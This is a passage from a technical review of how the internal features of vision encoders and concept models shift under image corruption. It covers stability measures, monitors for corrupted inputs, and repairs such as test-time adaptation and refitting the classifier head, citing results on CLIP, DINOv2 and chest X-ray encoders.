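Feature measures compare the activations a_k on the clean image with the activations a′_k on its corrupted copy. If S and S′ are the sets of features active on each, the share of clean-active features that stay active is

retention = |S ∩ S′| / |S|

Top-k overlap and Spearman's rank correlation are the same measures as in the concept-model experiments. For K features without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the change in a feature's rank. The standardised shift, |a′_k − a_k|/σ_k, divides a feature's movement by its standard deviation across clean images, as Zhang and colleagues did when ranking one model's concepts. Finally, the change in the lead of class A over class B is

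Δm = Σ_k (W_Ak − W_Bk)(a′_k − a_k)

An invented example shows how much the results of these measures can differ. An image of a cockatoo has five active features, and three corruptions change them as follows. The weight listed for each feature is its weight for "cockatoo" minus its weight for "egret".

| Feature | Spread σ | Weight | Clean | Fog | Blur | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
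| White plumage | 4 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Branch | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Crest | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Curved beak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The head also has an offset of −2, so the cockatoo's lead on the clean image is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. To compute a cosine as well, assume the embedding consists of only these five features, at right angles to one another.

| Measure | Fog | Blur | Occlusion |
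|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Retention | 5/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average standardised shift | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Cockatoo's lead | 3 | −1.5 | 3 |

Blur is the only corruption that changes the answer, yet it has the highest cosine similarity and a perfect rank correlation. It removes the two weak features that carry all the evidence for the cockatoo and leaves the strong, irrelevant features unchanged. Fog makes the branch the strongest feature without changing the answer. Retention correctly separates fog from blur, but it doesn't separate blur from occlusion, which hides the irrelevant branch. Occlusion has the largest average standardised shift because the branch feature has a small spread and its value changes by a large amount.

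The lead is the right measure for the decision, but it can stay the same when a gain in one feature cancels a loss in another. With more than two classes, one has to check the lead over every rival class. The other measures are still needed when the features serve as an explanation.

Rank correlation can overstate the stability of a sparse autoencoder's features because nearly all the units are at zero. If a program breaks ties by unit number, the inactive units keep their order. With 30,000 units and 64 active ones, the rank correlation would then be about 0.99 even if corruption replaced every active unit. Giving tied units the same average rank avoids this. Retention ignores units that corruption switches on, so it should appear alongside the number of newly active units.

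### Does global similarity predict behaviour?

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that it does. They computed their stability measures for four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders under nine types of corruption. They tested classification accuracy on one encoder of each kind, using a large CLIP model with zero-shot classification and the largest DINOv2 model with a linear classifier. Across the nine corruptions, the average loss of accuracy correlated at 0.89 to 0.94 with the average cosine measure or radius, on both ImageNet and Food101, a set of food photographs. The two measures gave nearly identical correlations, as expected from their close mathematical relationship.

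Within each corruption, accuracy also fell roughly linearly as the measures rose. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to half of the test images and used it to predict accuracy on corrupted versions of the other half. They describe the errors as low.

These corruptions were mild. CLIP's average radius on ImageNet was 0.108 under defocus blur, and any two versions of an image with that radius have a cosine of at least about 0.977. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to between 59.0% and 67.3%, depending on the corruption. A nearly straight line over such a short range may not continue to the cosines of 0.59 to 0.81 that Zhang and colleagues measured at severity 5. Radius also didn't rank the corruptions perfectly by accuracy loss. Defocus blur gave CLIP its largest radius, but glass blur reduced its accuracy more (9.4 points against 8.3).

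The linear relationship can hold even if radius often fails to predict the result on a single image, because averaging removes most of the differences between images. Suppose we sort images by radius into four equal groups, and accuracy falls from 72% in the most stable group to 66%, 60% and 54% in the others. These averages lie exactly on a straight line, but 54% of the least stable images still get the right answer, and 28% of the most stable ones get a wrong one.

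The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score separates individual successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. In this example, the AUC of the group number is only 0.58. The radius measures only how far an embedding moves, not the direction it moves in or the correct class's original lead. For depth estimation, where a network predicts the distance to each point in a scene, Liu and colleagues averaged over the images in each of four groups before plotting the relationship.

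### Predicting single failures in language models

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested how well cosine similarity predicts individual failures. They trained small attention-only transformers to continue arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers and compared the network's internal state at the final position with its state on the clean sequence. When the 10-layer network still gave the right answer, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.95 in every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer.

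Cosine alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. Garg and Beck calculated the AUC separately for each corruption rate. Heavier corruption lowers both the cosine and the chance of success, so if the rates were pooled, cosine could predict success just by reflecting how much of the input was missing.

The result was weaker in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Garg and Beck corrupted the questions these models answered by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences between them. The internal states often stayed close to their clean versions whether or not the answer was right, especially with misspellings and irrelevant sentences. A linear probe that used all the numbers in the corrupted state predicted success better than cosine did. Garg and Beck suggest that the pretrained models store the relevant information in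 particular combinations of features that a single angle can't capture.

Part of the probe's advantage over cosine may have a simpler explanation. Any wrong answer to a corrupted question counted as a failure, even if the model also gets that question wrong without corruption. A probe can learn to recognise difficult questions, but cosine measures only how far corruption has moved the state. This hardly matters in the arithmetic experiments, because the 10-layer network was right on 99.9% of clean sequences. Repeating the comparison only on questions that the pretrained models answer correctly without corruption would show how much of the probe's advantage remains.

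The output also changed non-linearly with the size of the movement. A linear approximation predicted the change in the correct token's score well when the state moved a quarter of the way from clean to corrupted. For the full movement, its error was several times larger in failed cases than in successful ones. When several layers remain, the change in the lead should therefore be measured directly rather than estimated from the network's slope at the clean input.

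### Movement relative to the distance between queries

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, asked whether small movements of a text embedding cause disproportionate changes in search results. They took 190 queries for video scenes, made small edits to each, and ranked about a million video frames by their similarity to the original and edited queries. Their measure of instability is 1 minus rank-biased overlap, a weighted average of the overlap between the two lists at every depth, with the most weight at the top. They then define

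brittleness = log(instability × distance between queries / distance moved)

where the distance between queries is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) over all pairs of original queries, and the distance moved is the cosine distance between a query and its edited version.

Dividing the distance moved by the distance between queries corrects for the baseline. If b is the average cosine between queries, this ratio is (1 − c)/(1 − b), which equals 1 minus the centred cosine similarity. Brittleness thus compares the change in the results with the loss of centred similarity.

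Paraphrasing a query or reducing it to keywords changed the search results most, and instability generally rose with the distance the embedding moved. But brittleness was highest for trivial edits, such as changes to punctuation or capitalization. Tran and Rossetto conclude that CLIP overreacts to such edits, and adding a full stop should not change the search results.

The formula exaggerates this pattern, however, because cosine distance is proportional to the square of the distance between two embeddings. Suppose that instability is proportional to how far a query moves. A query with a cosine distance of 0.01 moves 0.14, and one with a cosine distance of 0.09 moves 0.42, three times as far. If their instabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, dividing by the cosine distance gives 10 and 3.3, so the smaller edit looks three times as brittle. Dividing instead by the distance moved, √(2 − 2c), would remove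 this effect.

### How the results depend on the dictionary

A whole-embedding measure needs only the embedding, but a feature measure also needs a list of features, called a dictionary, and different dictionaries can give different answers. For example, if corruption turns a two-dimensional embedding from 80 to 100 degrees, its cosine with the clean version is 0.94. Suppose one dictionary has features pointing at 0 and 90 degrees, another has features at 45 and 135 degrees, and a feature is active when the embedding's projection onto it is above zero. The turn then switches off the 0-degree feature in the first dictionary, while both features in the second stay active.

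| Dictionary | Clean activations | Corrupted activations | Retention | Top unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 90° | 0.17, 0.98 | 0, 0.98 | 1/2 | unchanged |
| 45° and 135° | 0.82, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.82 | 2/2 | changed |

The two dictionaries give different but correct descriptions of the same movement of the embedding. In the first, one feature disappears but the top unit stays the same. In the second, both features remain but their order changes.

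Sparse autoencoders can differ in this way when only the random seed changes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 of them on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. They counted a unit as reappearing in another run if the directions of that unit and some unit in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many units appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

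The units that seldom reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the reproducible units, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions than removing reproducible units, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. As a group, however, these units covered much the same region of the space in every run. The autoencoders often seem to have divided a shared region along different directions, as in the example with the plane.

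If a unit that appears in few training runs switches off under corruption, the failure may be specific to one autoencoder. For such units, measuring how much of the embedding stays within the whole group's region would be more reliable than tracking each unit separately. Single-unit results are easier to trust for units that reappear in most runs.

Good scores on the usual tests don't establish that a dictionary contains the network's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders for language models with versions in which some weights were fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their units, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a classifier that used only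 a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in the model without disturbing others.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The TopK type recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all the features in an easier version of the data where they were equally common.

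The reappearance of most units across 96 runs is still good evidence that trained autoencoders learn shared structure, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. But a reproducible unit may not be the feature the network uses, and a partly random unit can look interpretable. Both studies examined language models, so the figures for image encoders could be quite different.

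### A measurement protocol

Measuring stability starts with running each clean image and its corrupted copy through the same frozen network and saving the embedding, features and class scores from both runs. The means, spreads and thresholds should be estimated on a separate set of clean images. It also helps to mark the images that the classifier gets wrong when clean, so that existing errors aren't attributed to corruption.

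Measuring the same quantities on unrelated inputs gives a baseline. For cosine similarity, the baseline is the average cosine between each clean image and the corrupted copy of a different, randomly chosen image, reported beside the average for the true pairs. Top-k overlap and retention also need this baseline, because some features are active on nearly every image and would survive any corruption. If images of different birds share four of their top five features, an overlap of four between a bird image and its blurred copy is not evidence of stability. When the dataset has several classes, choosing the unrelated image from the same class gives a stricter baseline.

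Results should be plotted against severity, separately for each type of corruption, because a single average can hide the point at which features start to switch off. Five equally spaced severity settings are a reasonable start, given what Liu and colleagues found for JPEG compression. Any claim that a measure predicts failure needs an AUC for single images at a fixed severity, as well as a correlation between averages.

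Each feature's stability can be described by its average signed shift and the scatter around that shift, both divided by the feature's spread on clean images. Reporting the two separately distinguishes shifts common to all images from changes that differ between images. A full description also includes retention, newly active features and the effect on the class's lead. Showing the whole distribution over features is better than showing only its mean, since a classifier may depend on a few features in the tail.

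If the features behind a decision seem unusually fragile, the last step is to compare them with many random feature sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features activate on clean images. Without matching, weakly activating features will look fragile because they start closer to their thresholds. A sparse autoencoder also needs repeat measurements with dictionaries from several seeds and with a partly random one. If the partly random dictionary gives the same retention and the same link to accuracy, the result reflects how the embedding moves in general and is not evidence about the concepts that the trained units appear to represent.

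## Detecting and repairing the failure in deployed systems

The stability measures described so far compare a corrupted input with its clean copy, but a deployed camera in fog produces only the foggy image. A monitor therefore has to compare each new image with statistics collected earlier on clean images, and some of the most common statistics hardly change when concepts change order. Repairs have been more successful. Several recover part of the lost accuracy without labels, so at least some of the information needed must survive the corruption.

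### Why norm and entropy monitors miss the change

A monitor that needs little compute can record the usual length of a feature vector, or the usual entropy of its values, and raise an alarm when a new image falls outside that range. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a monitor would raise no alarm for DCBM even at the highest severity, because the concept vector's length changes by less than 0.1% and its entropy by less than 0.001.

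The length and the entropy are both sums over all the concepts, so they stay the same if "crest" and "long neck" exchange their values. No threshold on either one can detect a pure reordering.

The softmax hides most other changes as well, because DCBM's 2,048 outputs are nearly equal. If they vary by a fraction r around their average of 1/K, then

length ≈ (1 + r²/2) / √K and entropy ≈ log K − r²/2

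If r = 0.04, which is plausible given the small spreads that Zhang and colleagues report, erasing every difference between the concepts would shorten the vector by only 0.08% and raise the entropy by 0.0008. Corruption could therefore destroy all the concept information while the changes in length and entropy stay within the measured limits.

The Label-free and Post-hoc models have no softmax, so the length of their concept vectors can vary more. The length of a CLIP embedding can't be used for monitoring, because CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. For DCBM, a monitor could use the standardised scores, whose average square on clean images is 1. But that average can stay at 1 when corruption both weakens the signal and shifts the scores. For example, if corruption halves every standardised score, then adds 0.87 to some and subtracts it from others at random, the average square is about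 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

### Statistics over many images

A batch of images offers more to measure than a single image does. Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025), in *Uniformity First*, computed how tightly a batch of CLIP embeddings z clusters, using the average of

exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖²)

over pairs of images. They call this the uniformity loss, and it is higher when the embeddings are more alike. It closely tracks the baseline similarity, because the distance between embeddings of length 1 depends only on their cosine. Computing it requires neither labels nor clean copies. The table shows some of their results for a version of CLIP trained on the LAION images, with all corruptions at severity 5.

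| Images | Accuracy | Uniformity loss | Entropy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 67.0% | 0.513 | 0.75 |
| Artistic renditions | 74.4% | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.9% | 0.538 | 1.22 |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 0.601 | 1.06 |
| Glass blur | 11.8% | 0.735 | 2.70 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 0.855 | 3.77 |

Uniformity loss was higher under all 15 corruptions than on any of the three sets of uncorrupted images. Prediction entropy separated corrupted from uncorrupted images less cleanly, since it was higher on ImageNet-A, an uncorrupted set, than under the brightness corruption.

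Adachi and colleagues used these numbers to diagnose the problem but did not test them as an alarm. A camera that watches the same street all day would produce similar embeddings even without corruption, so the reference value has to come from that camera. A normal uniformity loss also doesn't guarantee correct answers, as ImageNet-A shows.

Adachi and colleagues tested whether CLIP can name the corruption in an image by comparing each corrupted image with sentences such as "a photo corrupted by fog". CLIP recognised fog 79% of the time and motion blur 76%, but it recognised contrast changes, impulse noise and shot noise less than 1% of the time. Over all 15 types it was right for 24% of images, compared with 7% for guessing. The embedding may still contain usable traces of the other corruptions, because a classifier trained on corrupted examples could find directions that the sentences don't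 match.

### Monitors that use individual features

Researchers have also tried monitors based on individual features, mostly to recognise inputs unlike the training data. One approach stores an activation profile for each class, for example how often each neuron is active on clean photographs of cockatoos. A new image gets a low score if its active neurons don't match the predicted class's profile well. Another approach splits CLIP's score for the predicted class into contributions from individual neurons and looks for unusual combinations. Contributions are more closely tied to the decision than activations are, because a neuron that adds nothing to the class score can't trigger an alarm.

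Both approaches are weaker when the predicted class is wrong. If corruption removes the crest and the classifier predicts "egret", the monitor compares the remaining features with an egret's profile. Those features may fit the profile well, since they produced the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the ranks of concepts instead of their size, but rank-based monitors remain untested for this failure. Without a clean copy of the image, a rank monitor would have to compare the image's top-ranked concepts with those that usually rank highest for the predicted class, so it would have the same weakness as activation profiles.

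The monitor would also have to tolerate harmless reordering of concepts. If it raised an alarm every time DCBM's top concept changed under mild fog on CIFAR-10, most of the alarms would be false. A fair test would fix the false alarm rate and compare how many wrong answers the monitor catches with how many flagging the classifier's least confident answers would catch.

### Lost or misread

The right repair depends on where the failure occurs. If corruption has removed the information from the image, neither a new head nor changes to the encoder can recover it. If the image still contains the information but the embedding does not, changes to the encoder can help. If the embedding contains it in a form that the frozen head decodes incorrectly, either a new head or changes to the encoder can address the problem.

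Adachi and colleagues argue that corrupted embeddings have lost information, so that correcting them afterwards isn't enough. Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let X be the clean image, X′ the corrupted image and Z the embedding computed from X′. Then Z can't contain more information about X than X′ does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; X′)

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If H stands for uncertainty, one can rewrite the inequality as

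H(Z) ≤ H(X) + H(Z|X) − H(X|X′)

As corruption gets worse, the original image becomes harder to recover, so H(X|X′) grows. If the other terms on the right stay about the same, the upper limit on the variety of the embeddings falls.

This is only an upper limit, and the variety of clean embeddings may have been far below it. Embeddings can also become more alike without losing class information. For example, halving each embedding's distance from the mean raises the uniformity loss, but a head with doubled weights and adjusted offsets would give the same scores. Experiments are needed to determine whether the information has been lost.

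### Refitting the head on corrupted images

The most direct test of misreading is to freeze the encoder and train a new head on corrupted images. If accuracy recovers, the embedding still contained the information needed for the task.

Adachi and colleagues trained linear probes on a few labelled images from each corruption and tested them on the rest. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, a probe with ten images per class averaged 20.7% accuracy, below the original zero-shot classifier's 23.1%. On a second set of ten corruptions, chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, zero-shot CLIP averaged 32.1%, compared with 15.1%, 24.1% and 28.6% for probes with one, five and ten images per class.

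Accuracy was still rising with the number of examples, so the poor results may come largely from small samples. A probe for 1,000 classes has to learn 512 weights per class from ten images, whereas the zero-shot classifier starts with useful weights derived from text. The ten-image probe still beat zero-shot CLIP on a few corruptions. For elastic distortion, which warps the image, it raised accuracy from 13.2% to 17.7%. Those embeddings evidently contained some class information that the original weights did not decode correctly.

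### A study of chest X-rays

Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, trained a head on far more corrupted data. They studied four frozen JEPA encoders, which learn by predicting the representation of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. CheXWorld, X-WIN and RadJEPA were trained on medical images, and I-JEPA on ordinary photographs.

On top of each encoder, Mansur and colleagues trained a small network, the predictor, and a linear classifier for 14 findings such as diseases of the lung. The predictor computes a correction and adds it to the embedding z:

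z_p = z + W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ z))

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. The original version of this head learned from 78,468 clean X-rays. The researchers then tested it on images with Gaussian noise, altered brightness or altered contrast, and under two attacks that need only the system's outputs. SPSA tries random changes to find a direction that pushes the embedding away from its clean position. The Boundary Attack starts with a change large enough to alter the prediction and gradually shrinks it.

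I-JEPA under Gaussian noise had the lowest cosine similarity between clean and perturbed images, at 0.33. Mansur and colleagues call this an encoder-level measurement, but their formula uses the predictor's output z_p, so the value depends on both the encoder and the original predictor.

The lowest cosine didn't always mean the most damage. For CheXWorld and X-WIN, changes in brightness and contrast produced the lowest cosines, about 0.4, at the first of four levels, but accuracy kept falling up to the fourth. However, the levels don't simply increase in severity. The brightness levels multiply the pixels by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.2, so the first darkens the image drastically. Darkening may move the embedding far but preserve most of the detail, while strong brightening can push pixels to their maximum value and erase the differences between them.

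To repair the head, Mansur and colleagues trained it further on clean images and perturbed copies together. The loss was

½ (error on the clean image) + ½ (error on its copy) + (1 − cosine between the two outputs)

so the head had to classify both versions correctly and also give them similar outputs. The copies used the same five types of perturbation as the test, each at its most damaging level. After this training, the cosine was above 0.97 in nearly every case.

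The next table shows the AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, before and after the repair. A value of 0.5 is chance.

| Test at the strongest level | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, original head | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SPSA | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.70 |
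| Gaussian noise | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Brightness | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Contrast | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
| Average | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.68 |

I-JEPA had the largest average gain, 0.10. Since its encoder never changed, the noisy embeddings must have contained information that the original head failed to use correctly. In contrast, RadJEPA's AUC under altered brightness stayed at 0.53, below the 0.63 on clean images, even though the new head had trained on this perturbation. In that case, the information was probably missing from the embedding or from the image itself.

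Part of the gain may be unrelated to corruption. In a separate test on clean images, a plain linear classifier on I-JEPA's embeddings reached 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the original head. The original head was thus a poor classifier, and 200 more rounds of training might have improved it even without the perturbed copies. The repaired head also does better on noisy images than the original head did on clean ones, which fits this explanation. Giving the original head the same extra training on clean images alone would show how much the perturbed copies contributed.

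The results also depend somewhat on the random seed. When Mansur and colleagues repeated the repair with three other seeds, CheXWorld's average was 0.58 instead of 0.62, which halves its gain. The other three encoders' averages changed by less than 0.01.

The rise in cosine to 0.97 is weaker evidence than the rise in AUC, because the training loss rewards a high cosine directly. A head can also raise it without making anything more stable, by adding the same long vector to every output. Suppose that a clean and a noisy output have length 1 and a cosine of 0.33. Adding a vector of length L at right angles to both changes the cosine to

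(0.33 + L²) / (1 + L²)

which is 0.97 when L is about 4.6. The difference between the two outputs is exactly what it was before, and the classifier's offsets can cancel the added vector. Nothing suggests that this accounts for the whole result, but the average cosine between different patients' outputs would reveal it.

Mansur and colleagues also tried a codebook, a fixed list of 128 vectors learned from clean images. For the vector at each of 49 or 64 positions in the X-ray, the system finds the nearest vector in the list. They hoped this would remove the effect of small disturbances, because a slightly altered vector usually has the same nearest neighbour.

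With the codebook, AUC fell under perturbation for all four encoders. It fell from 0.70 to an average of 0.55 for I-JEPA, from 0.70 to 0.63 for CheXWorld, from 0.59 to 0.51 for X-WIN and from 0.64 to 0.58 for RadJEPA. Under the same perturbations, the codebook did worse than the original head for three encoders and better for CheXWorld (0.63 against 0.54), although the two tests used different numbers of images.

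Mansur and colleagues conclude that a discrete bottleneck alone doesn't provide robustness. Their design doesn't quite test that, because it adds the codebook vectors back to the unrounded features before classification, so any noise in those features can bypass the codebook. Passing only the codebook vectors to the classifier would be a fairer test.

### Correcting normalisation at test time

Other repairs change how the encoder processes an image, using only unlabelled images from the new conditions. The earliest successful ones relied on batch normalisation, a step in many older networks that rescales each feature as

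(a − m) / s

where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation on the training images. Suppose that m is 2 and s is 1, and that fog lowers the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5. A feature that was one standard deviation above its mean on the clean image falls from 3 to 1.5. With the stored statistics, its normalised value is −0.5, and a ReLU would switch it off. With statistics from foggy images it is (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, the same as before the fog.

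*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) re-estimated the batch normalization statistics from 32 unlabelled corrupted images and left all the weights unchanged. ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to corruption. A network already trained to resist corruption improved from 58.1% to 63.3%. The features also became more similar to those of the clean images at every severity of Gaussian noise.

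This is good evidence of misreading inside the encoder. Normalisation only shifts and rescales each feature, so it can't create information. The information the correction recovered must still have been present when the features reached the normalisation step. Without the correction, a later ReLU may have erased that information, and a new head could not then have recovered it.

CLIP's vision transformers use layer normalisation instead, which computes the mean and standard deviation from each image's own features. There are no stored statistics to replace, but each feature also has a learned scale that can be adjusted. Mint, the method by Bao and colleagues, treats CLIP's own predictions as provisional labels and adjusts the scales to move the resulting classes further apart, which counteracts variance collapse. It also blends the text embeddings with the average image embedding of each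 provisional class. Running averages carry information from one batch to the next, so the method works even if images arrive one at a time.

At severity 5, Mint raised accuracy from 59.0% to 71.0% on CIFAR-10-C, from 35.8% to 44.1% on CIFAR-100-C and from 39.6% to 47.0% on ImageNet-C. These gains recovered 41%, 25% and 22% of the accuracy lost to corruption. When Mint processed one image at a time, its accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower. Mint took 67 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 21 seconds for unmodified CLIP.

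Provisional labels are useful only if enough of them are right. Bao and colleagues prove that a small training step on such labels strengthens the class part of the embedding if the predictions depend more on the class than on irrelevant content or noise. Severe corruption can break that condition.

UnInfo, the method by Adachi and colleagues, adds small trainable matrices to the encoder's attention layers. It trains them to make predictions more confident, while the uniformity loss keeps the embeddings apart. Without that loss, the encoder could become confident by assigning every image to the same class. UnInfo gives this loss more weight when the predictions carry little information about the images. It makes its predictions using a slowly changing average of the added matrices.

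UnInfo raised accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 23.1% to 27.1%. It also improved accuracy at every lower severity, and slightly improved accuracy on clean images, from 67.0% to 67.8%. Preserving accuracy on clean images matters because a deployed system often can't detect whether an image is corrupted, so a repair that harmed clean images would need a reliable monitor to switch it on only for corrupted ones.

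Mint's average accuracy in the same comparison was higher, at 29.1%, but unlike UnInfo, it did not improve accuracy under every type of corruption. It raised accuracy under glass blur from 11.9% to 28.5% but lowered it under defocus blur from 28.3% to 24.9%.

On glass blur, a new linear head trained with ten labelled images per class reached only 12.7% accuracy, while Mint reached 28.5% without any labels. Much of the class information must have survived in the blurred images, and changing the encoder made it far easier to use. The new head was somewhat disadvantaged, however, because it had to learn its weights from a small sample. Under Gaussian noise, no method in the comparison exceeded 13%. Either the noise had destroyed most of the information, or the first predictions were too poor for adaptation to build on.

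### Retraining the encoder

Liu and colleagues instead retrained CLIP's encoder before deployment. They used 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet images with JPEG compression of varying strength. If f is the original encoder and g the new one, the loss is

−(average cosine of g(x) and g(x′)) − λ (average cosine of f(x) and g(x))

where x is now an image and x′ its compressed copy. The first term makes the new encoder stable, and the second keeps it close to the original one on clean images. With λ = 1, the embeddings of compressed images moved closer to the clean ones and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

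Training for similarity alone is unsafe because an encoder can achieve a perfect cosine of 1 by outputting the same vector for every image, and that vector contains no information about any of them. With λ = 0, the loss does not penalize this solution, and CLIP became less accurate when Liu and colleagues removed the second term.

How large λ has to be depends on the baseline similarity b. The best constant vector points along the mean of the original embeddings, and its average cosine with them is √b. Leaving the encoder unchanged gives a loss of −c − λ, where c is the average cosine between clean and corrupted copies. A constant encoder gives −1 − λ√b. The unchanged encoder has the lower loss only if

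λ > (1 − c) / (1 − √b)

With CLIP's COCO baseline of 0.47, this requires a λ above 0.03 at a cosine of 0.99, which is typical of mild compression. At a cosine of 0.72, λ must exceed 0.9. For chest X-rays, where CLIP's baseline is 0.94, λ would have to exceed 1.6 even at a cosine of 0.95. A λ that is safe for ordinary photographs could therefore be unsafe for medical images. The calculation compares only two possible encoders, so it doesn't guarantee that training will avoid partial collapse.

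Retraining can also replace the features that a monitor or an explanation relies on. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applied an SAE trained on the original CLIP encoder to versions retrained to classify ImageNet photographs. After ordinary retraining, only 19% of the original features remained. A penalty on changes to the embeddings kept the overall geometry almost intact, with a CKA of 1.00, but preserved only 67% of the features.

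Morelli and colleagues then penalised the activation of features that had been inactive in the original encoder. This preserved 78% of the features, and average accuracy on four natural shifts was 64.6%, about the same as the 64.5% with the simpler penalty. They didn't test corruption, but the results matter for any repair that changes the encoder, because thresholds, activation profiles and concept directions from the old encoder may no longer fit the new one, even if a global measure such as CKA shows no change.

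### Which repairs need to know the corruption

Some of these repairs need examples of the corruption before the system goes into use, while others can wait until it appears.

| Repair | What changes | Corruption known in advance? | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned head, Mansur and colleagues | Predictor and classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder trained for similarity, Liu and colleagues | Encoder | Yes | No |
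| Few-shot probe, Adachi and colleagues | Head | No, but it needs images from the new conditions | Yes |
| New batch statistics, Benz and colleagues | Stored means and standard deviations | No | No |
| Mint, Bao and colleagues | Feature scales and text embeddings | No | No |
| UnInfo, Adachi and colleagues | Small matrices added to the encoder | No | No |

Pruning a concept model to its stable concepts also requires corrupted examples in advance, although it still helped when those examples didn't include the test corruption. Preparing for one corruption can make a model less robust to others. Benz and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a network on Gaussian noise improved its robustness to noise but reduced its robustness to fog and contrast changes.

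Repairs at test time don't require guessing the corruption in advance, but they assume that the next image will resemble recent ones. Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which could collect a few pictures after the weather changes. Statistics collected in fog would fit poorly once the car enters a tunnel. These methods also don't entirely avoid corrupted data during development, since Adachi and colleagues chose UnInfo's settings using four of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

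Higher accuracy after adaptation wouldn't show that a concept bottleneck model's concepts had recovered. The experiments with Mint and UnInfo measured classification from text embeddings, not whether named concepts returned to the values or order they had on clean images. To check this, someone who adapts a concept model's encoder would have to run clean images and their corrupted copies through the adapted model and compare the concept scores, as Zhang and colleagues did with the frozen encoder.
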